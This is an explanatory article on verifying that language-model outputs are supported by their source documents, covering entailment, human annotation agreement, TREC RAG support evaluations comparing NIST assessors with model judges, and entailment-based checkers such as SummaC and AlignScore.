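# Checking that a model's output is supported by its sources when there is no answer key

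## What does it mean for an output to be grounded, and why is there no answer key?

A language model is a program that has learned to write text by training on large amounts of it. Given a set of documents, it can produce a summary, an answer to a question or a long report. Researchers call the output grounded when the documents support what it states. Doctors who use a model to consult the medical literature and lawyers who use one to summarise precedents need grounded output, but models often make unsupported statements. Metropolitansky and Larson point out in *VeriTrail* (2025) that this happens even when models are instructed to keep to the documents.

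Checking an output is hard because the model paraphrases its sources and keeps no record of which passage each sentence came from. To check a sentence, a reader has to find the relevant passages and compare their meaning with that of the sentence.

An output's source is the set of documents it should be based on. A claim is a single statement that a reader can check against the source without other context. "He was 25 years old" is not a claim, because nobody can check it without knowing who he was and when. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give a version that can be checked: "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." Under the definition Metropolitansky and Larson use, a claim is supported when a careful reader would naturally infer every part of it from the source, with no added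 assumptions or outside knowledge.

### Three claims about leaks

For example, a source might read, "The plant had 12 leaks in 2024 and 9 in 2025. Inspectors traced three of the 2025 leaks to worn valves. The valves will be replaced in 2027." A model summarises it as "Leaks fell by a quarter in 2025, after the valves were replaced. A third of that year's leaks came from worn valves." The summary contains three claims in two sentences.

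| Claim | Basis in the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks fell by a quarter in 2025. | 12 leaks, then 9: a drop of 3 in 12 | Supported |
| The fall came after the replacement of the valves. | Replacement due in 2027 | Contradicted |
| A third of the 2025 leaks came from worn valves. | 3 of 9 | Supported |

The summary scores 67% if we count claims and 50% if we count sentences, since the first sentence contains the error. It scores zero if a summary passes only when everything in it is supported. All three figures are correct, so "percent supported" means little unless the reader knows whether claims, sentences or whole summaries were counted.

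Most research on summaries officially uses the strict rule, under which one bad sentence makes the whole summary fail. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human annotators apply this rule when they give a summary a single overall label. They had five language models judge each sentence in four well-known datasets, then compared the human labels with the average and the minimum of those judgments. The average matched the human labels better for all five models on two datasets, and for three of the five on the other two. Annotators seem to pass summaries that are mostly right, even when the official definition is strict.

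### Copied text and restated text

If the model only copied sentences, a short program could check its output by searching the source for the same string of characters. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes such a test for quotations from interview transcripts. The software standardises the characters, removes spaces and looks for the quote in the transcript, so deciding whether a quote passes takes no human judgement. On ten transcripts, 95.0% of the quotes from DeepSeek-V3.2 passed, compared with 46.9% of those from GPT-5.4. Some of that gap may reflect how each model interpreted the instruction to quote.

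A match shows only that the words appear in the source. "The plant had 12 leaks" appears word for word in the source above, but it would still mislead readers in a paragraph about 2025. After finding a match, the reader still has to check the context, but this takes little work.

String matching fails on the leak summary. The source supports the claims "fell by a quarter" and "a third" but contains neither phrase. The clause "the valves were replaced" is false, even though it is the closest to the source's wording.

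Text of this kind is abstractive, meaning that it restates, combines or infers from a source instead of copying it. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) describes a scale from pure quotation to free composition. If Q is the set of quotes behind a sentence and u is the sentence, then in a paraphrase Q ⇔ u, meaning that the two carry the same information. One step further along the scale, Q ⇒ u, so the sentence may drop details and draw conclusions but adds nothing that the quotes do not establish. Worledge and colleagues use "abstractive" only for text beyond that point, which contains claims that no quote backs. This is narrower than the usual meaning.

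Annotators took over 40% longer to check sentences against citations when quotations were reworded as paraphrase, and three times as long for some of the most freely worded text. Quotations are therefore faster to check, but the same annotators rated the more abstractive answers as much more useful.

Checking is difficult partly because one sentence can draw on several passages. Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments*, linked human-written news summaries to their source articles and found about 2.7 matching passages per summary sentence, partly because different articles repeat the same fact. Sometimes no single passage is enough. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine the claim that a company acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. One passage mentions the first purchase, another the second, and a third the strategy, so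 only the three together support the claim. Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, found that when earlier summarisers merged sentences, the results were mostly grammatical but often unfaithful to the article.

Other sentences need arithmetic, like the quarter and the third in the leak summary. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists three films lasting 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. To check the claim, the reader must add the running times and also know that these three films make up the trilogy. Others need an inference. One of the systems that Worledge and colleagues studied was asked whether two films had directors from the same country. It correctly answered "No" from passages that described one director as Argentine and the other as British, though no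 passage stated the answer.

### What entailment requires

A checker therefore has to detect entailment. A passage entails a claim when the passage, if accepted as true, establishes the claim. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) classifies pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. "Two women are hugging each other" entails that two women are showing affection. A passage contradicts a claim when it establishes the claim's negation. All other pairs are neutral. For example, a passage saying that some musicians are performing doesn't establish whether they are famous. Entailment in one direction does not guarantee entailment in the other. A drop from twelve leaks to nine entails a fall of a quarter, but a fall of a quarter does not entail those counts, since a drop from forty to thirty is also a fall of a quarter.

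Under the standard definition, repeated in the overview of *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, a competition for entailment software, a text entails a claim if a typical reader would infer that the claim is "most likely true". Korman, Mack and colleagues object to this definition in *Defining Textual Entailment*. From "John entered a million-ticket raffle", they point out, a reader may infer that John most likely lost, yet the text leaves open who won. They require instead that a reader be justified in inferring the claim itself, which is the better standard for grounding. The leak source, for example, makes it likely that fewer valves will fail in 2028 but does not establish that they will.

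Korman and colleagues' definition is still somewhat vague. "There are Algerians in Paris" entails that there are Algerians in France only for readers who know where Paris is, and a chemist will accept inferences that a layman cannot follow. So "no outside knowledge" can't be taken quite literally, and two careful readers may disagree. Korman and colleagues also show that entailment does not always carry through a chain. Each line of a long proof may follow obviously from the line before, even though nobody reading only the axioms would be justified in inferring the theorem. Similarly, when a system writes notes on its sources and then notes on those notes, each step may be supported by the one before even if the sources don't support the final claim.

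### Supported, true, and actually used

Entailment concerns what follows from a text, whether or not the text is true. "The moon is made of green cheese" entails that the moon is made of cheese. If the plant's staff miscounted the leaks, the claim "leaks fell by a quarter" can be supported by the source and still be false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of their framework and treat the quality of the source as a separate matter.

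It is also common for an output to be true but unsupported. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss a BBC article about the London mayoral election that never mentions the year. A model's summary added "2016", which was correct but unsupported. They call content from outside the source an extrinsic hallucination and content that misrepresents the source an intrinsic one. Contradiction is the clearest intrinsic case. For example, "After the valves were replaced" contradicts the leak source, while "After the plant hired a new safety manager" adds a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. A checker can identify the contradiction from the source alone but must look elsewhere to find out whether the addition is true.

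Confusing faithfulness with correctness can badly distort a measurement. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define both for an answer and a short reference text R. A faithfulness rule flags the answer if it contains any claim c that R does not entail. A correctness rule flags it only if R entails the negation of c, or if c is a specific factual claim and false. A true claim that R does not entail is therefore flagged under the first rule but not the second. In their experiment, a human annotator labelled 900 answers for correctness, and language models then labelled the same answers. Under a faithfulness-style prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 answers by one small model that the annotator had passed. With a prompt that distinguished claims missing from R from claims R contradicts, it flagged 40.

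Which of the two rules is right depends on the task. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that people should specify the reference, whether a document or the real world, before calling something a hallucination. For a summary or a cited report, the reference is the source, so an unsupported addition is a failure even when it is true.

Support also differs from reliance, which is whether the model used the source to produce the claim. A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training and then attach a document that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use this example to show that the output looks the same either way, so comparing the claim with the document cannot reveal whether the model relied on it. Tests that change the documents the model is given can reveal this.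 Using one such test on questions based on Wikipedia, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one citation in seven pointed to a document the model had not relied on.

### Why a reference summary is no answer key

The answer key for an abstractive output would be a gold mapping, a trusted record that links each part of the output to the exact part of the source it came from. People can make something close to this by hand, as Ernst and colleagues did for 100 sets of about three news articles each. Their five annotators, selected and trained over several rounds, produced 2,256 links. On 31 sentences that all five annotated, the words any two of them marked in the articles overlapped by 0.717 on average, where 1 would mean identical choices. That is good agreement for such a task but still well short of a fixed key. The larger obstacle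 is that every new summary needs a new mapping. For their training data, some 44,500 sets of articles, Ernst and colleagues used an automatic aligner.

For years researchers used an easier substitute. They had a person write one good summary, then counted how many words the model's summary shared with it. The usual measure is ROUGE. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) explains that it scores shared words or short word sequences or, in the ROUGE-L variant, the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. The paper also warns that a small change can reverse a fact while barely changing the score.

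In the leak example, suppose the human reference is "Leaks fell by a quarter in 2025, before the valves were replaced." The model's false sentence differs from it in one word of twelve and scores 0.92 on single-word overlap, but the fully supported sentence "In 2025 the plant recorded nine leaks, down from twelve" scores 0.36.

The reference itself is not always grounded either. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators examine summaries of 500 BBC articles and found unsupported content in 76.9% of the human-written ones. This is partly because the dataset uses each article's opening sentence as the summary, and journalists put information there that the rest of the article never repeats. Across the model and human summaries in the study, ROUGE scores correlated with human judgments of faithfulness at only 0.16 to 0.20. A simple entailment model that compared each summary directly with the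 article reached 0.43. That is still far from reliable, but it led researchers toward checking summaries against the source instead of the reference.

### Scoring the checkers

Any method that replaces the answer key will make mistakes, and accuracy hides them when unsupported claims are rare. *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (2019) gives a medical example in which a system that always reports a rare disease as absent is highly accurate but useless. Suppose a report has 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported. A checker that approves every claim is 90% accurate. A second checker that flags 20 claims, 8 of them correctly, is clearly better, even though it is only 86% accurate.

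Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unsupported, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), here 0.53. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims passed. It is 83% for the second checker and 50% for the first, which approves everything. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of verdicts beyond what chance would produce. It equals (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected from random verdicts in the same proportions. Kappa is 0.46 for the second checker and zero for the first.

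Some studies treat supported claims as the positive class, which changes what precision and recall mean. Kappa can also measure agreement between people. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.81 on a shared set of 300 answers, while ROUGE-L, with its cut-off tuned on separate data, scored between 0.35 and 0.47 against the main annotator.

There are three families of methods for checking outputs without the gold mapping. Trained people can read the source and judge each statement. Automatic checkers, either models trained to recognise entailment or general language models prompted to act as judges, can take a source and a claim and return a verdict. Or the system can cite its sources as it writes, so that evaluators can score how many statements have the support they need and how many citations contribute any support. These families overlap, since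 a person or an entailment model usually scores the citations. The vocabulary is also unsettled. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and counted 300 evaluation metrics.

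## How do human annotators judge support, and how far do they agree?

Annotators can disagree about support because, for example, one checks whether the source mentions a fact and another checks whether the source establishes it. Rashkin and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving everyone the same test, which they call Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The annotator reads a set of passages P and a statement s, then decides whether it would be accurate to say "According to P, s".

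### Filling in the context

The test needs a statement that makes sense by itself. In the framework's main example, a user asks a chatbot about George Harrison's first solo album, and the chatbot answers that it was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user asks how old he was at the time, and the chatbot replies that he was 25. Nobody can check that reply without its context, so the annotator has to work out its explicature, the sentence rewritten with its context filled in: George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" came out.

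The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release, November 1968, but not his age. Harrison had turned 25 that February, so it is accurate to say that, according to the paragraph, he was 25 when the album came out, and the reply passes.

In the formal definition, the context c consists of the preceding conversation and the time t, and E(c, s) is the explicature of sentence s in that context. The sentence is attributable to P if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, E(c, s)" "with a chosen level of confidence". The time matters for sentences such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which was false in 2010 and is true now. Some sentences have no explicature because their meaning is unclear. If the chatbot had replied "it was 25", the annotator could not tell what "it" meant. Questions such as "Have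 you heard that album?" are clear but assert nothing, so the framework excludes them.

Annotators work in two stages and don't need to write explicatures down. In the interpretability stage, they see the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and say whether they understand all of the output. If they do, the attribution stage shows them the source, and they say whether it supports all the information in the output. Hiding the source at first keeps annotators strict about unclear writing, which people tend to forgive. Someone who has already read the source can guess whom an ambiguous "she" refers to.

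### Agreement on four datasets

Rashkin and colleagues tested the method with nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, none of them linguists. During a pilot, the annotators had to justify every rating in writing, and the researchers used the justifications to find common mistakes and revise the instructions. Five annotators then rated each output, and the majority rating was taken as the result. The annotators rated 200 outputs from each system, along with human-written reference texts.

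| Dataset and task | Model outputs rated attributable | References rated attributable | Agreement on attribution | Agreement on interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC, answering questions in conversation | 22–88% | 88% | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, informative chat | 20–92% | 16% | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| CNN/DM, news summaries | 87–99% | 54% | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| ToTTo, describing tables | 85–89% | 91% | 0.74 | 0.84 |

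The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but works with any number of annotators. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer on attribution 88% to 92% of the time.

The ratings also differed between systems as expected. On QReCC, models trained for the task scored about 88% when given the source document and less than 26% without it. On news, a system that only copied sentences scored 99%, compared with 87% for one that wrote its own. The human references in Wizard of Wikipedia scored low because the people who wrote them were free to add their own opinions and experiences.

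The attribution percentages can mislead because they count only outputs that passed the interpretability stage. One small model without task training scored 83% for attribution on QReCC, but annotators could interpret only 43% of its answers, so only 36% passed both stages.

Two of the researchers then rated 50 examples from each of two datasets and discussed them until they agreed. Their alpha with the annotators was 0.61 for attribution on news summaries and 0.54 on QReCC, lower than the annotators' agreement with each other. Alpha for whether the news summaries were interpretable was −0.04, no better than chance. The researchers were usually stricter. Many disputes on QReCC were about names. In one, the answer was that "john mayer" had created a charity fund, but the matching sentence in the source gave only his surname. The annotators had trained together, so part of their agreement may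 come from shared habits in judging such cases.

### Which labels to offer

Under AIS, annotators give the whole output a single yes or no. Rashkin and colleagues chose this because sentences that are fine separately can mislead when combined. For example, moving a sentence can make its "they" refer to the wrong people. But a "no" doesn't show what went wrong. Other schemes add a middle label for partial support, or separate claims that the source contradicts from claims it never mentions. The leak source from the previous section, in which the valves are due for replacement in 2027, shows what each scheme records.

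| Sentence | Yes or no | Three levels | With a contradiction label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks fell by a quarter in 2025, after the valves were replaced. | No | Partial support | Contradicted |
| Leaks fell by a quarter in 2025, after the plant hired a new safety manager. | No | Partial support | Not in the source |
| The valves were replaced in 2025. | No | No support | Contradicted |

The three-level scheme gives the same label to a false statement about the valves and an unverifiable one about a manager. The usual wording of the lowest level is also a poor fit for contradictions. In the TREC evaluations described below, "no support" means that the passage is completely irrelevant, but the leak source is highly relevant to the false claim that the valves were replaced in 2025.

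Partial support is also hard to score. A sentence with one supported detail out of five gets the same label as a sentence with four. Some evaluations count partial support as half a point and others count it as zero. Splitting the sentence into smaller units avoids the problem but requires more judgments.

### Judging long summaries clause by clause

In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) measured the benefit of judging smaller units of a summary separately. They first surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 73% included no human evaluation of long summaries. Of the other 44 papers, 37 collected a single judgment of each whole summary.

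They then collected both kinds of judgment on the same 120 summaries, with three annotators for each. Half the material came from SQuALITY, a set of science fiction stories of about 5,200 words, and half from PubMed, a set of biomedical articles of about 3,100 words. In the whole-summary version, annotators rated faithfulness on a scale. In the fine-grained version, the researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, and annotators marked each piece, usually a clause, as faithful or not. The summary's score is the average:

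F = (1/n) × (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ), where each Fᵢ is 1 for a faithful clause and 0 for an unfaithful one.

On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators fell from 14.0 when they rated whole summaries to 7.8 when they judged individual clauses. The drop was largest for the stories, from 18.5 to 6.8. Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order, but the clause scores gave more precise estimates from the same number of summaries.

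A smaller spread in scores doesn't prove that the annotators agreed about which clauses were wrong. Averaging reduces the spread because one odd verdict among many barely moves the score, and two annotators can reach the same score by flagging different clauses. A separate test gives better evidence. Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 clauses and left 50 others unchanged. Annotators classified 93% correctly, and their agreement was 0.71 on the version of kappa for more than two raters. Planted errors, such as a swapped name or an added "not", may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

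In the same test, some annotators saw highlights on source sentences that were likely to be relevant. The highlights made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 92% whether software or the researchers had chosen them. They reduced the time spent on each of the first five clauses from 116 seconds to 85 with the software's choices and 60 with the researchers', but this advantage disappeared once annotators knew the story.

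Most of the annotators surveyed afterwards said that the highlights could not replace reading the whole document. One good passage is enough to confirm that a clause is supported, but to reject a clause, an annotator has to make sure that no passage anywhere in the document supports it. The annotators therefore searched for names and synonyms before marking a clause unsupported. This is also why highlights helped least with unsupported clauses, which an overseer most wants to find.

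### Judging only a sample

Clause-by-clause annotation is expensive, so Krishna and colleagues tested how much of it could be skipped. They compared scores from a random half of each summary's clauses with scores from all of them, using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, and at 0.8 about nine pairs in ten are in the same order. The two sets of scores had a tau of 0.78 to 0.89, but using half the clauses raised the standard deviation between annotators by 30% to 40%. On PubMed, whole-summary ratings were more consistent than clause-by-clause ratings that used 30% of the clauses or fewer.

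Having annotators check a random sample of clauses works for scoring a system that makes errors often, but much less well for finding a rare error. If a summary has 20 clauses and one is unsupported, an annotator who reads a random half will miss the unsupported clause half the time.

Evaluators can also save work by checking only some of the passages a sentence cites, but the sentence may then lose credit because its support is in a passage nobody read. *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) instead has people annotate the sources. The dataset covers 2,366 questions and over 35,000 annotated retrieved passages, so researchers can test whether a new answer relies on the relevant ones. Someone still has to judge whether those passages support each new sentence.

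### People and GPT-4o at TREC 2024

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC, a yearly series of evaluations for search technology. One track in 2024 covered retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question from documents found by a search. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared judgements of support by NIST's human assessors with those by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The answers they judged came from 45 submissions and covered 36 topics taken from Bing searches, such as "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships".

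Annotators compared one sentence with one passage at a time and labeled the sentence as having full, partial or no support. Submissions could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but annotators checked only the first because of the limited budget. For example, one sentence about Swift and John Mayer cited three passages, and its "partial support" label was based only on the first.

The assessors made 10,907 judgments in total. On 22 topics, they made 6,742 judgments from scratch, and their labels matched GPT-4o's exactly 56% of the time. On the other 14 topics, they made 4,165 judgments while seeing GPT-4o's label, which they could keep or change, and the labels matched 72% of the time.

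The assessors and GPT-4o would match about 34% of the time by chance, given how often each used each label, so their 56% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o was also more lenient, finding no support in only 18% of the from-scratch pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors. Of the pairs in which the assessors found no support, GPT-4o agreed on about two in five and labelled about one in six fully supported.

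The 72% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the assessors may have anchored on the label they saw, staying close to it instead of judging independently. The results are consistent with this. Agreement on partial support, where people are least sure, rose from 12% of all pairs to 19%, while cases in which GPT-4o's label was full support and the assessor's was none hardly changed, at about 6%. But the topics were also different and may have been easier. Since nobody judged those 14 topics from scratch, the study can't separate the two explanations.

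Thakur and colleagues also examined which side was right when the two disagreed. They drew 15 disagreements at random from each topic, 537 pairs in total, and had another person judge them from scratch.

| Topics | Independent judge's kappa with GPT-4o | Independent judge's kappa with NIST assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor worked from scratch | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Assessor edited GPT-4o's labels | 0.27 | 0.07 |

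These kappas are low because the researchers left out every pair on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, so the independent judge could match at most one of them each time. On the from-scratch topics, the judge matched GPT-4o in 51% of the disputed pairs and the assessor in 31%. To estimate agreement overall, we would also need to know how often the judge would have confirmed the labels on which both agreed, which nobody measured. If that rate were 90%, the judge would match GPT-4o on about 73% of all pairs and the assessor on about 64%, a much smaller gap than the kappas suggest.

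The disputed pairs show that the assessors did make mistakes. One marked "no support" for a sentence saying that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19, although the passage gave both ages. Others accepted sentences that the cited passage didn't support, possibly because they already knew the topic. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, or chose "partial support" when the passage only shared the sentence's theme. Some disputes were about how strict to be. The independent judge chose "full support" for half of the pairs, while the assessors had chosen "no support" for 47%.

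The study did not have two people judge a random sample of the same pairs, so it is hard to say whether GPT-4o's 56% is poor or close to what two careful people would reach.

### What changed in 2025

The 2025 RAG track dropped the editing step for support. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIST assessors and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, judged support separately. Anchoring could therefore no longer raise their agreement. The track also replaced short search queries with requests of several sentences. It kept the three labels and still checked only the first citation. The human scores cover 17 requests.

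The model ranked the submissions much as the assessors did, but it again gave higher scores. It scored no submission's citation accuracy lower than the assessors did, and it scored many far higher. One submission's citation accuracy was 0.49 according to the assessors and 0.80 according to the model. When submissions were ranked by the share of their sentences with support, it placed 17th on the assessors' judgments and 6th on the model's.

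A new track, RAGTIME, asked for reports based on news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. To avoid bias, the organisers planned to have people rather than a model judge the short reports, which had a limit of 2,000 characters (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*). Assessors who could read the language of each cited document chose among the same three labels, but only full support counted. A sentence with several citations passed only if each cited document fully supported it on its own, which is a strict rule for sentences that combine facts from different documents.

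An error in assigning tasks left 7,961 of the 25,032 judgments the track needed undone, so GPT-5 Mini made them instead. On a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had judged, its precision and recall were both about 0.81. Lawrie and colleagues report that this was similar to their own agreement with the assessors when they checked a small sample of the assessors' work.

GPT-5 Mini was strict. Its labels produced nearly the same scores as treating every missing judgment as "not supported". A separate automatic scorer, built on Llama 3 70B, was lenient. It gave a sentence support score of 0.93 to the submission that the assessors scored highest, at 0.64. A result for one model judge is therefore weak evidence about another.

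Human annotators did not judge support in the long reports, of up to 10,000 characters, because it would have cost too much. These reports are closer to what research agents write.

### Can models replace the assessors?

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, examined papers on long-form generation at the main language-processing conferences. By their count, the share of such papers at the ACL conference that used human evaluation fell from 66% in 2023 to 44% in 2025. Only about half of the human evaluations they analysed came with guidelines, so readers often can't tell what the annotators were asked.

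Thakur and colleagues conclude that model judges can be a reliable alternative for assessing support. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), a shorter version of the study with two NIST staff members added as authors, repeats this conclusion. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied the related task of judging whether a document is relevant to a query. They found that automatic judgments could replace manual ones for scoring whole systems, and that giving human assessors a model's help had no obvious benefit to justify its cost.

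Search researchers, however, have held for decades that human relevance judgments are far better than automatic ones, as *Auto-Judge* (2026) recounts. That belief grew out of comparisons with simple word-overlap measures, so it may not hold for language models. More recently, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* that people who compared two answers side by side gave reliable and cost-effective results relative to model judges, though they studied answer quality in general and not support alone. Mei and colleagues point out that researchers also use human judgments to test the model judges. Without human judgments, researchers would not know when a new model judge goes wrong.

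Much of the case for replacing human assessors with a model rests on how well the model ranks systems. In the 2024 study, GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the submissions similarly, with a tau above 0.79, despite agreeing on only 56% of individual labels. Each submission's score averaged about 150 from-scratch judgments, so scattered errors largely cancelled out. A judge that is equally generous to every submission also leaves their order unchanged. Neither effect helps a reader who wants to know whether a particular sentence is supported.

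Models may also make the same mistakes. When Llama 3.1 405B judged the 537 disputed pairs, its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 on the from-scratch topics, and its kappa with the assessors was −0.20. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Several submissions to the track also had GPT-4o in their names, which suggests that GPT-4o judged some answers it had written. Newer models will make fewer of GPT-4o's mistakes, but people must still judge the same pairs, without seeing the models' labels, to find the mistakes the models share.

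## How do entailment-based checkers work?

An entailment-based checker compares the claims in an output with passages from the source and scores how well the passages establish them. Most designs follow the same six steps, although some skip one or two.

1. Split the output into claims, which may be whole sentences or smaller facts.
2. Restore missing context, so that "they fell by a quarter" becomes "leaks at the plant fell by a quarter in 2025".
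3. Choose the passages to compare with each claim. For a short source, this can be every sentence. For a long one, a search has to pick out a few candidates.
4. Score each pair of passage and claim, usually as a probability of entailment from 0 to 1.
5. Combine the scores across passages to get one score per claim, then across claims to get one score for the output.
6. Compare the scores with a threshold to get verdicts.

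If E(p, c) is the score for passage p and claim c, the usual formula is:

s(c) = the maximum of E(p, c) over all passages p

S = (1/n) × (s(c₁) + s(c₂) + … + s(cₙ)), where c₁ to cₙ are the claims in the output.

The formula takes the maximum over passages because one good passage is enough to support a claim. The mean over claims then measures how well the source supports the output. The table applies the formula to the leak summary, using invented scores and treating each sentence of the source as a passage.

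| Claim | "12 leaks in 2024 and 9 in 2025" | "three of the 2025 leaks to worn valves" | "will be replaced in 2027" | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks fell by a quarter in 2025. | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| The fall came after the replacement of the valves. | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| A third of the 2025 leaks came from worn valves. | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

The summary's score is the mean of the last column, 0.47. With a threshold of 0.5, the checker accepts the claim that leaks fell by a quarter and rejects the false claim about the replacement. But it also rejects the claim that a third of the leaks came from worn valves, which the source supports. The figures of nine and three leaks are in separate sentences, so neither sentence entails the claim by itself.

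If the checker treats those two sentences as one passage, the last claim's score rises to 0.90. All three verdicts are now correct, but the mean rises to 0.64, so the summary as a whole passes despite its false claim. The minimum, 0.22, would fail the summary, but with that rule a single mistaken low score would also fail a good summary. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) uses the harmonic mean, which is more sensitive to low scores than the ordinary mean and is 0.44 here.

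Taking the maximum over passages also ignores evidence against a claim. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests several checkers, including one with a stricter rule that rejects a claim if any sentence contradicts it, even if another sentence supports it. However, a long source contains many sentences that the checker could mistake for contradictions.

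Many checkers use a threshold of 0.5. Chen and colleagues study a way to set the threshold from labelled examples. For each of n example outputs, they find the lowest threshold at which every claim left after filtering is correct. They sort these n thresholds in ascending order and, for a tolerated error rate α, choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, this is the 90th lowest. After filtering, at least 90% of new outputs should contain no false claims, as long as the new outputs resemble the examples. The guarantee failed when they didn't, and strict settings often removed so much that the remaining text was useless.

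### From questions to sentence pairs

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of classifying entailment. By 2020, NLI models had come close to human performance on standard datasets, which mostly pair one sentence with another, but they did badly at comparing summaries with whole articles. In one test from that year, an off-the-shelf model told consistent summaries from inconsistent ones with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

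Some researchers instead built software that generates questions from the summary, answers each one from both the summary and the source, and compares the answers. For the leak summary, one question might be when the plant replaced the valves. The summary implies 2025 or earlier, while the source gives 2027. FEQA, a 2020 metric, generates questions only from the summary, which reveals unsupported statements. QuestEval, from 2021, also generates questions from the source, which reveals omissions. These methods are slow, and a mistake in writing a question, answering it or matching the answers can make the result wrong.

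In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) showed that earlier attempts to use entailment had failed largely because the inputs were too long. In their main example, the last sentence of a three-sentence summary has no support in a four-sentence document, yet an NLI model given the two full texts put the probability of entailment at 0.91. They then ran the model on every pairing of a document sentence with a summary sentence, which gave this matrix.

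| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the maximum of each column and averages the results, giving 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the score would be 0.985. This version needs no training beyond that of the NLI model, and a low score can be traced to the sentence that caused it.

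It can pass an unsupported sentence because of a single unusually high score. The other version uses the whole column, sorting the scores into bins and counting how many fall into each. With five equal bins, the first column becomes [2, 0, 1, 0, 1], because two scores are below 0.2, one is between 0.4 and 0.6, and one is above 0.8. A small trained layer gives each bin a weight and adds up the weighted counts to score the sentence. Laban and colleagues used 50 bins and learned the weights from 10,000 artificial examples. This version was about two points more accurate, but its scores are harder to trace back to particular source sentences.

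The SummaC paper tested different passage lengths. With one NLI model, the balanced accuracy of the simpler version of SummaC rose from 56% on full texts to 71% when it compared each summary sentence with two source sentences at a time. Results were poor when the source passages were shorter than the piece of summary being checked, since one source sentence can rarely support a whole summary. SummaC processed about 430 documents a minute, compared with 20 to 40 for the question-answering methods.

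### Longer passages and smaller claims

AlignScore (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cuts the source into longer passages of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words). It scores each output sentence against every passage, keeps each sentence's highest score, and averages those scores. A passage of this length can contain several of the facts behind a sentence, though a cut may still separate them. The model's 4.7 million training examples came from seven kinds of task, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase detection and summarisation.

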